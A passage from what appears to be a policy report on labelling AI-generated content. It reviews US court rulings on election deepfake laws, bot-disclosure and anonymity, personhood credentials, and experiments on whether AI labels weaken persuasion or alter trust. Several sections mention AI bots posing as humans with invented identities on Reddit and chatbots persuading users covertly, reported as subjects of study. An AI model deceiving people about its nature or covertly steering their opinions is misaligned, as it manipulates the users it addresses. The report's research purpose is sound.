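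Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that a label of that size would drown out the joke it was attached to. At this stage he thought a more narrowly drawn label might be constitutional, and he left in force the requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

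Mendez's final ruling, the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), was harsher. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them. But he applied strict scrutiny to both the ban and the label, which meant the state had to use the least restrictive means available. California had compared its label to campaign finance disclosures, which face an easier test. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists are making creative work, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

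California then offered to drop the size requirement, the label's most obvious defect. The label still failed, because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes made to deceive. The audio notice failed for a similar reason, since it applied only to fakes that candidates made of themselves.

Mendez preferred remedies that don't make speakers say anything, such as defamation suits, education and fact-checking. One of his examples was Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to other people's posts. These notes are labels too, but the speaker does not have to write them, and they work only if somebody notices the fake.

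The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove some election deepfakes and label others. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked it for a different reason, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Other state laws that make platforms enforce labelling could also conflict with Section 230, but Congress could write an exception into a federal labelling law.

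California appealed on 19 September 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs from January and March 2026 but no decision. The ruling on AB 2839 protects only the three plaintiffs, so the state formally keeps the power to enforce the law against others.

### Hawaii and Montana

Two more federal judges ruled against state laws on election deepfakes in 2026. Hawaii's law prohibited people from recklessly distributing realistic fakes in political adverts unless the fakes carried a disclaimer. As in California, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered an existing recording also had to cite the original. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

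The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) concern the scope of the law more than the size of its label. The law punished people for creating a "risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or changing voters' behaviour, and Park thought officials could interpret that to suit their politics. She also found that Hawaii had not shown that education or existing laws would be inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that media literacy would help people recognise deepfakes but said it would cost more, and under strict scrutiny a higher cost alone does not justify restricting speech.

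Montana's law comes closer to a simple labelling duty. It requires a disclaimer on AI-generated election material that runs within 60 days of an election and depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. "It just requires disclosure," the law's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator whose mailers had targeted three candidates, challenged the law. His lawyers, who also represent Kohls, objected to disclaimers drafted by the government.

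On 16 September Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). She stopped the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his political committee. They had good reason to fear enforcement, because candidates had already filed complaints about them during the primary (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The ruling was preliminary, and everyone else in Montana still has to comply.

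Legislators limit these laws to hostile fakes near an election to restrict less speech, but judges then object that the law singles out a topic or a viewpoint. The limits also leave some fakes uncovered. *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, a 2025 law review note, points out that Michigan's 90-day window would have missed a fake picture of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's campaign shared well before the primaries. Rules about harm to candidates would also miss Trump's fake endorsement from Taylor Swift, since he posted it to help himself. The note recommends narrow labelling rules that regulate the manner of speech rather than its content, but the judges in California and Hawaii did not view their states' laws as rules of this kind.

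A law that required labels on realistic fakes about any subject would avoid some of these objections but would cover far more speech. General provenance laws take this approach and put most of the duties on AI companies, so individual speakers have less to object to. None of the three rulings settles whether such a law is constitutional or whether a company's chatbot can be made to identify itself. The rulings are also a poor guide to how European courts would treat the EU's AI Act, because those courts ask whether a restriction on expression is proportionate, which is usually easier to meet than strict scrutiny.

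More informative labels need not be much longer. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed that broadcasters announce when a political advert contained AI-generated information. The privacy group EPIC objected in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the announcement would be the same for an AI-written jingle and a fake video of an opponent. EPIC's suggested wording for the fake video is only five words longer than the Commission's. EPIC also appealed to the audience's right to know who is persuading it, but neither wording would tell viewers who that is.

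### How enforcing a bot label can unmask a person

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the law scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that requiring all bots to identify themselves raises free speech problems, even though the burden looks light. People speak through bots, so restricting a bot restricts the person using it. Some automated accounts are also jokes or works of art that depend on the audience being unsure what they are. Lamo and Calo want legislators to target particular harms in particular settings, though they don't claim that every bot rule is unconstitutional.

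Critics object that enforcing a labelling law could pressure anonymous authors to reveal who they are, even if the law doesn't require them to give their names. Suppose an anonymous account criticises a mayor, and the mayor's supporters report it as an unlabelled bot. Someone then has to decide whether a person runs the account. The posts alone rarely settle this, so the easiest way for a human author to clear herself is to show identification or appear on a video call. If she refuses, the platform may label her as a machine or remove her account.

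Automated checks would still force some anonymous users to prove that they are human. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of a platform's 200,000 anonymous human users, 2,000 people would have to do so. The burden would fall hardest on people whose opponents are organised enough to file reports. An early draft of California's bot law would have required platforms to act on users' reports of unlabelled bots, but legislators removed that requirement. Its removal reduced the danger to anonymous users but also made the law harder to enforce.

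### Narrower duties

One reply is to require disclosure that a message is AI-generated without identifying the person using the AI. Most of the AI laws already do this, and it largely meets the objection based on *McIntyre*, at least until someone disputes whether an account is a bot. However, many supporters wanted labels to identify the sender, and an "AI" label would not have told r/changemyview users who was experimenting on them.

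Another option is to limit the labelling duty to large senders. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes*, propose three tiers based on an account's reach. Small accounts could stay fully pseudonymous. Accounts with moderate influence would have to prove their legal identity to the platform, which would not make it public. The largest would also need independent fact-checking before the platform promoted their posts on politics, health or finance. They point to Reddit, where volunteer moderators tend to add entry requirements as their communities grow.

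The middle tier would protect McIntyre and most people like her, but it is not a sender label, because readers would never see the name. It would help investigators find a sender afterwards, but governments could also demand the names from the platform, and hackers could steal them. The top tier would almost certainly be challenged in the United States as a restriction on speech before publication.

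Reach is also a poor measure of covert influence. Khachaturov and colleagues cite the Zurich experiment as evidence of the threat, yet its 33 accounts mostly wrote single replies to single posts and might well have stayed in the lowest tier. A small account can also become prominent by accident, as when a celebrity shares its post. The proposal is inconsistent about whether such spikes count. In one place a single viral post moves an account up a tier, and in another the platform averages reach over about three months to discount them. That difference could decide whether a whistleblower with one important document has to hand over her passport.

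The third reply is to limit the duty to commercial and political messages. The commercial half is easier to defend because of *Zauderer*. Political speech has the strongest protection, which is why the deepfake laws failed, although rules that make organisations name themselves in paid election adverts have survived. In elections, American courts have therefore accepted sponsor labels more readily than AI labels. But a duty limited to adverts and elections would not cover covert campaigns about vaccines, wars or universal basic income that neither sell anything nor seek votes.

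### Agencies labelling their own messages

Constitutional objections are much weaker when a legislature requires a government agency to label its own messages. The First Amendment protects people from the government, and an agency has no free speech right against the Congress that created and funds it. Congress can tell the Environmental Protection Agency to sign its posts, much as an employer can tell staff to use the company's letterhead. An agency also doesn't need anonymity to protect it from a hostile majority, because it is supposed to answer to the public.

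The free speech objection still applies where a labelling rule reaches private speech. Officials keep some right to speak as private citizens, so a rule that covered their personal accounts would need to separate official posts from private ones. A law could also go wrong by putting the duty to label on people who pass a message along. In the Thunderclap case, Congress could require the agency to include its name in the message it wrote, but forcing 980 supporters to add a government disclaimer to their own posts would be compelled speech. Paid influencers are an easier case, because the agency can make disclosure a term of the contract. The president might also argue that Congress was interfering with his office, which is a separation-of-powers question unrelated to anonymity.

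### Proving that a sender is human

If labelling AI-generated messages puts anonymous people under suspicion, an alternative could be to let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for this. An issuer must give each person no more than one credential, and it must be impossible to trace how a person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

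In one design, a person first shows an issuer, perhaps a government office, that she is real and has not enrolled before. The issuer might check a passport or scan her iris. Her phone generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret, and gives the public one to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys.

When a website later asks whether she is human, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation showing that she holds the private key to some entry on the list without revealing which entry. The phone also combines her secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym:

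pseudonym = *H*(secret, website)

Here *H* is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the pseudonym to the secret. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same website, so she cannot open a hundred accounts there or return under a new one after a ban. On another website her pseudonym is different, and the two sites cannot match them. (They might still recognise her by her internet address or her writing style.)

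The credential shows that a person enrolled and that whoever is using the account has access to that person's key, but not who wrote a message. The holder can paste in text from a chatbot, let an AI agent run the account, or sell the credential to somebody who will. The credential also doesn't reveal a message's sponsor or purpose, so a paid propagandist can pass the check as easily as anyone else.

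Requiring a credential for each account can make it harder to pose as many different people. The Zurich team would have needed 33 credentials for its 33 accounts. It could still have posted all its comments from one account, at about a dozen a day, but any user who looked at the account's history would have seen that its invented life stories contradicted one another. However, one person may be able to collect several credentials if several issuers operate independently.

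Making the credentials compulsory would bring back part of the anonymity objection. A refugee without papers might be unable to enrol, and a dissident might not trust the office that scans her eyes, however good the cryptography is. Even if the credentials were voluntary, readers might come to distrust everyone without one. Governments are a particular problem as issuers, because a government that wanted fake citizens could enrol them itself, and the privacy that protects real users would make the fake ones very hard to find.

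## Experiments on whether AI labels weaken persuasion

Making speakers label their messages is easier to justify if the labels protect the audience. To test this, researchers ask people for their opinion on a policy, show everyone the same persuasive message with a randomly assigned label, and then ask for their opinion again. If a label protects people, those who see it should change their minds less. So far, people have mostly changed their minds just as much when told only that the message came from an AI. They have changed their minds much less when warned that the AI might be trying to persuade them.

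### How far AI messages move opinion

A label can only weaken a message that would persuade without it, and AI messages often do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a conversation of two to six rounds with a chatbot moved people who saw no label 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment on universal basic income, one group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, this was a shift of 21 percentage points towards the chatbot's position.

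Part of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions can last. Earlier in the same project, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. Afterwards, those who had talked to the favourable chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who had talked to the balanced one, and a gap of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

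These results come from paid participants and from topics on which persuasion was likely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 policy positions from a pool of 688, mainly because a chatbot in an earlier study had been unusually successful at arguing for them. This is sensible in a test of labels, since a label can't reduce persuasion unless there is some to begin with. But the same chatbot would probably be less persuasive on a question that most people had already made up their minds about.

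### An AI label on a written argument

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on ordinary text. In a July 2024 survey, they gave each of 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Few people have firm opinions on these subjects. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, the language model GPT-4o wrote one message per policy, relying on evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand.

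Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated it, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third read nothing about its author. Most people believed what they read: 94.6 percent of the AI-label group and 89.3 percent of the human-label group, or 92.0 percent of the two together. (The preprint's abstract gives 94.6 percent for both groups, which is really the figure for the AI label alone.)

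The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjusting for the policy and for people's starting opinions, the AI-label group moved 0.11 points more than the group that saw no label, and 1.04 points less than the group that thought a human expert had written the message. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was, whether they intended to share it, or how confident they were in their opinion.

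A study that is too small can miss a real effect, so the confidence intervals matter. The 95 percent interval for the AI label compared with no label runs from −1.73 to +1.96 points. A 1.7-point reduction would be a little under a fifth of the average shift. Anything larger is hard to reconcile with the data, and the interval rules out a label that halved the effect. The interval for the AI label compared with the human label runs from −2.89 to +0.80 points, which allows for a larger reduction of up to 30 percent of the message's effect.

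Gallegos and colleagues argue that a labelling law should be judged by comparing labelled messages with unlabelled ones, because messages written by humans would normally carry no label under such a law. This is reasonable for an anonymous leaflet or web page, but less obviously so for a bot with a human name and biography, because without the law its readers would think they were hearing from a person.

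Only older participants reacted clearly to the label. The AI label shifted their views 3.13 points less than the human label did, with an interval from 0.46 to 5.80 points. The researchers examined five characteristics, including age, and the result only just remained significant after they corrected for this. Because the result compares the AI label with the human label, it does not show that adding an AI label to an unsigned message would make older people resist it more.

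A bigger problem is that the label described the AI as "expert". No law requires an AI label to include such praise, which may have cancelled out some distrust. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a more realistic label in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They recruited 3,861 British adults by randomly sampling addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

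People who saw this label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but their support for the policy was almost the same as everyone else's. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the technology, which was still common when the survey ran in mid-2024.

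Wang and colleagues' experiment cannot establish whether the label damaged the article's persuasiveness as well as its credibility. They asked about support only once, after every participant had read a version of the article, so the design cannot show whether the article changed any minds. If it did not, the label had no persuasion to weaken. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is therefore the better evidence on persuasion, despite its odd label.

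### An AI label on a chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a plain AI label that they made hard to miss. Before talking to the campaign's chatbot, one group had to look at a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and a banner above and below the chat repeated the message. Afterwards, 97.8 percent of this group remembered the label. Opinions moved by 13.1 points in this group and by 12.6 points in the group without a label.

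The researchers then used an equivalence test to check whether these two results were practically the same. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would disregard, then assume the true effect is larger than that unless the data show otherwise. In an ordinary significance test, they start by assuming that the label has no effect and check whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, the label may have no effect, or the study may be too small to detect one.

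Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose a limit of 3.7 points. They tested and rejected the claims that the label reduced persuasion by at least that much and that it increased persuasion by at least that much. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −3.7 and +3.7. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to +2.08.

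The limit of 3.7 points was quite generous, since a label that reduced the chatbot's 12.6-point effect by that much would have been worth having. But the interval is narrow enough that the result would also have passed with a limit of 2.1 points. The label therefore removed at most about a sixth of the chatbot's influence, which is close to the maximum that Gallegos and colleagues' data allow for written text.

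The label's lack of effect in this experiment is easy to explain, since almost everyone knew without it that they were talking to an AI. That explanation does not apply to the written messages. When Gallegos and colleagues showed people a message without a label, only 31 percent thought an AI had written it, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label changed what most readers believed about the author but did not change how much the message persuaded them.

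The content of the messages may explain both results. The messages from GPT-4o and the campaign chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and readers may have judged that evidence without caring much who had collected it.

### When people think they are talking to a human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a belief they held that was either a conspiracy theory or at odds with expert opinion. They told half of the participants that they were talking to an AI, and falsely told the other half that they were talking to a human expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither what people were told nor the model's writing style made a significant difference.

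Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favoured a model that ignored both the speaker and the style by more than 500,000 to one. The losing model had six additional terms, for the speaker, the style and their combinations, and this method penalises a model for each superfluous term, so the ratio is not the odds against a small effect of the speaker alone.

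The word "expert" was also vague. In comments at the end, only 45 percent of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, while 21 percent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but the experiment was at best a weak test of what happens when people believe an AI is a person.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more convincing deception and found a large difference. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who disliked the Covid-19 vaccine, and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Some knew they were debating an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers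 added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. They gave the AI the same prompts for both groups.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. People rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom, although the researchers had predicted that the AI would have the advantage. The share of people converted to scepticism did not differ significantly between the groups, at 18 percent with the human label and 12 percent with the AI label.

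The size of the gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If the 554 people who remained were in three groups of similar size, the 87 were about a third of those who had been through the deception. People who are hard to fool may also be hard to persuade. As a rough check, if none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average drop under the human label would have been almost 9 points, which is still more than 7 but not by much. The true difference is probably between this estimate and the reported one.

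Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and because the public has become warier of AI. Either could be right, but a simpler possibility is that Ballot and colleagues' participants believed they were talking to a human, while many of Boissin and colleagues' did not.

A third experiment suggests that claimed expertise matters more to persuasion than being human. In *Artificial Influence*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief of theirs with ChatGPT, thinking they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the subject, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. Compared with the supposed survey participant, the supposed expert reduced people's certainty significantly more, but ChatGPT under its own name did not.

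These results are the most relevant to the Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which bots posed as people with professional or personal experience of the subject. An AI label on such an account replaces a false identity with a true one, which could matter much more than labelling a chatbot that everyone recognises. But the false identities in these experiments helped an AI talk people out of mistaken beliefs. A label that makes a bot less persuasive when it spreads conspiracy theories can also make it less persuasive when it refutes them.

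### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment read a card that included the AI label, the chatbot's instructions and the position it would argue for. The card also stated that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion and would rely on facts and expert opinions. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, compared with about 13 in the other two groups.

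After adjustment, the card reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95 percent interval, 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. People who read the card also argued back more in the chat, where 15.5 percent used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages. About a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards, so the effect on those who took it in may have been larger.

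The card contained so much information that it is unclear which part worked. People may need to know which position the chatbot will defend, or it may be enough to know that it has an agenda. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much more general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It said that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It did not say whether any of this applied to the conversation people were about to have.

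In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 59 percent. The first experiment was about housing policy, and the second covered fifteen political questions. In the second, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for. Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who saw only the general warning. These effects are nearly the same, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true difference could be as large as about 3 points in either direction.

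Pooled across both experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which looks a little less impressive than the percentage reduction. The percentage depends on how far the unwarned participants moved, which varied a lot by topic. Still, two research teams working in different countries and with different AI models both found that telling people about persuasion reduces it by roughly half.

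The openly persuasive chatbot changed participants' views on basic income considerably, even though they rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. They may have recognised its purpose only after its arguments had begun to work, which would be a reason to put a disclosure before the conversation, as both teams did.

A warning that the AI favours the opposing party has a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT's task was to persuade them of the view most economists hold while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the party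 they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

The strongest version reduced persuasion by 28 percent and the milder one by 23 percent. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who completely abandoned it fell from 34 to 22 percent. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people stayed engaged, writing and arguing more.

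Here the warning made people less willing to accept accurate information. Opponents of a truthful chatbot could use the same tactic, and a health ministry that honestly says its chatbot is meant to encourage vaccination could also make people less receptive to accurate information from it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test the warning on a chatbot that was correcting falsehoods.

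The table groups the main results by what each disclosure was compared with.

| Experiment | What people learned | Comparison | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote the message | No author given | None found; a reduction of more than 1.7 points is unlikely |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | No label | None found; a reduction of more than 2 points is unlikely |
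| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote the message | A human expert wrote it | 1.0 point less, not significant |
| Boissin and colleagues | They are talking to an AI | They are talking to an "expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | They are talking to an AI | They are talking to a human | 5.9 points less |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI systems can have instructions to persuade | No warning | 48 percent less |
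| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This AI has instructions to persuade them, and what those are | AI label only | 6.8 points less, about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI is biased against their party | No warning | 28 percent less with the strongest warning |

### Pictures, falsehoods and emotional appeals

AI labels do seem to make pictures less persuasive. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's main claim less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. They were also less inclined to share the post, though these effects were smaller. This fits the idea that the source matters more for testimony than for argument, since a picture of a flooded street persuades people that the street flooded only if they think a camera took it.

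The one direct test of whether AI labels weaken a false article found no such effect. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, described in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues showed people a misleading article written by AI. The article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, even though readers who cannot check an article's claims have to rely on its author. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading did not help. A stronger warning in advance made people trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of this particular article.

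Debunking, which means explaining afterwards what was wrong with the claims, did help, but only debunking and the advance warning together removed the article's influence completely. Debunking requires knowing that the article is false, but a labelling law is supposed to help before anyone knows that.

It is unclear why a warning failed here but worked in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Their warning came before a conversation about political opinions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and people could question the AI and argue with it. They caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

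A chatbot that overwhelms people with evidence can also mislead them, even if nobody told it to lie. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from a study in which those instructions had made GPT-4o more persuasive but less accurate. In that study, 62 percent of its claims were correct, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. People cannot tell from an AI label which claims to doubt.

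Another gap in the research is whether labels weaken emotional messages. Gallegos and colleagues expect that AI labels may weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than the factual texts they studied, but they did not test such appeals. Orchinik and Rand provide a little evidence on warnings. They randomly assigned the AI in their housing experiment to use either facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across styles and topics.

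### Labels outside the laboratory

In all the conversation experiments, people had agreed to talk to the AI and were paid for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds before they could leave. Hardly any quit when they saw the disclosure card, but someone who receives the same card with a political campaign's message on their phone can simply close the message. If many people did, even the plain AI label could reduce a campaign's influence without making any individual conversation less persuasive. No one has measured this, so the experiments may underestimate how much labels reduce influence.

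These experiments may also exaggerate how much persuasion there is to prevent. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the researchers expected almost everyone using the covertly persuasive chatbot to encounter its arguments, but after five weeks only a third had done so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. By the end, 40 percent of these users had never seen basic income mentioned, and the chatbot had raised it in 3.4 percent of conversations.

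Repetition made little difference either. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as others, but their opinions changed no more. On the yes-or-no version of the question about monthly payments, the whole campaign shifted opinion by an estimated 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, so a label could not have prevented much. But the chatbot had instructions to be discreet, and a company willing to take more risks might achieve more.

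Even without a label, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to think their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. That gives a company that cares about its reputation some reason to avoid covert persuasion, but it does not deter someone who runs disposable accounts on other people's platforms.

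The experiments are weakest as evidence about bots that pose as people in discussion forums. None of them labelled bots in a real forum, where people read dozens of comments, see how others respond and may never notice who wrote what. Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that exposing a bot that pretends to be human could remove a good part of its influence. But they told participants directly whom they were talking to and excluded those who did not believe it, which is a much stronger treatment than a small tag beside a user name. An influence campaign in a forum can also work by making an opinion look popular, and none of the studies measured whether a label would prevent that.

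A disclosure of intent also depends on the sender being honest, and none of these experiments tested a false disclosure. Readers who trusted one might be less protected than if they had seen no disclosure at all.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning could avoid this problem because its wording does not depend on what the sender admits. A regulator could prescribe the exact text, as with health warnings on cigarettes. But a regulator who doesn't know which chatbots are manipulative would have to put the warning on all of them, and people would see it every day, mostly before harmless conversations. Each participant in these experiments saw a warning for only one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their own disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, and a warning on every chatbot would give people far more chances to start ignoring it.

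## Experiments on trust in labelled and unlabelled messages

AI labels did not significantly change people's policy opinions in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, but they can change how much people trust a message, the messages around it and its sender. Researchers measure these effects by asking people whether a claim is true or its sender trustworthy. Most of the effects are small, but several help dishonest senders or hurt honest ones, which matters if a law requires labels on millions of posts.

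### Sorting true posts from false ones

Ideally, a label would make readers doubt false AI-written posts and leave their trust in true ones unchanged. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found the reverse. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official Chinese science site had debunked. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5. Survey software randomly assigned whether a post carried a red notice at the top stating that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

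The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones, a pattern that Lin and Zhang call a truth-falsity crossover. They suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold and unaccountable, which makes accurate explanations less credible. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among people with a low opinion of AI. It still made false posts about food more credible to them, but by a smaller amount.

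A simpler explanation may be that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had chosen the posts in a pretest, keeping accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so greater uncertainty would have pulled the scores of both groups towards the middle of the scale and produced the same crossover.

Experiments in Western countries have mostly found that labels reduce belief in true and false items alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*,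 which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labels on AI images also made people believe and share true political news posts less.

The crossover therefore rests on eight posts in one country and needs replication before anyone bases a law on it. But labels do little to help readers tell true from false under the Western pattern either. A health agency that labels an accurate post should expect some people to believe it less, and a label on the rumour that the post is meant to correct may lower belief in the rumour by no more than that.

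### How labels affect unlabelled posts

People who see labels on some posts may draw conclusions about the unlabelled ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant saw 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. There were six posts for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, the researchers deliberately left a third of the AI images unlabelled and labelled a third of the human-made ones "AI-Generated".

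The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, the posts that worry legislators most. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 percent when it was not. But people in the groups with labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images.

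To find the overall effect, the researchers used a statistic called *d′*, which compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a *d′* of zero means that someone cannot tell true from false. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A reader with no general tendency to believe or disbelieve would judge roughly 59 percent of posts correctly without labels and 58 percent with them. The drop was only just statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that labels did not improve people's judgement overall.

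Participants seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it described only the image. They relied on the labels without particularly trusting them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67 percent thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, though there were none. Participants also kept relying on labels in the group where many labels were wrong, and this made them more likely to believe false claims whose AI images had no label.

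Viewers may have little basis for doubting a wrong label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at portraits. Their responses to AI-generated and real faces were equivalent on the measures used, but varied with the label.

The effect on true claims may matter less for now, because news organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI images. The researchers could not find enough real examples, so they had to write the true captions for this part of the experiment themselves. The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is a more practical worry, because old or misleadingly cropped photographs are much more common.

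### The implied authenticity effect

The "implied authenticity effect" is a narrower version of the same problem, in which labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more genuine. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, the organisation First Draft had asked about an "implied un-manipulated effect", by analogy with the implied truth effect of fact-checking labels.

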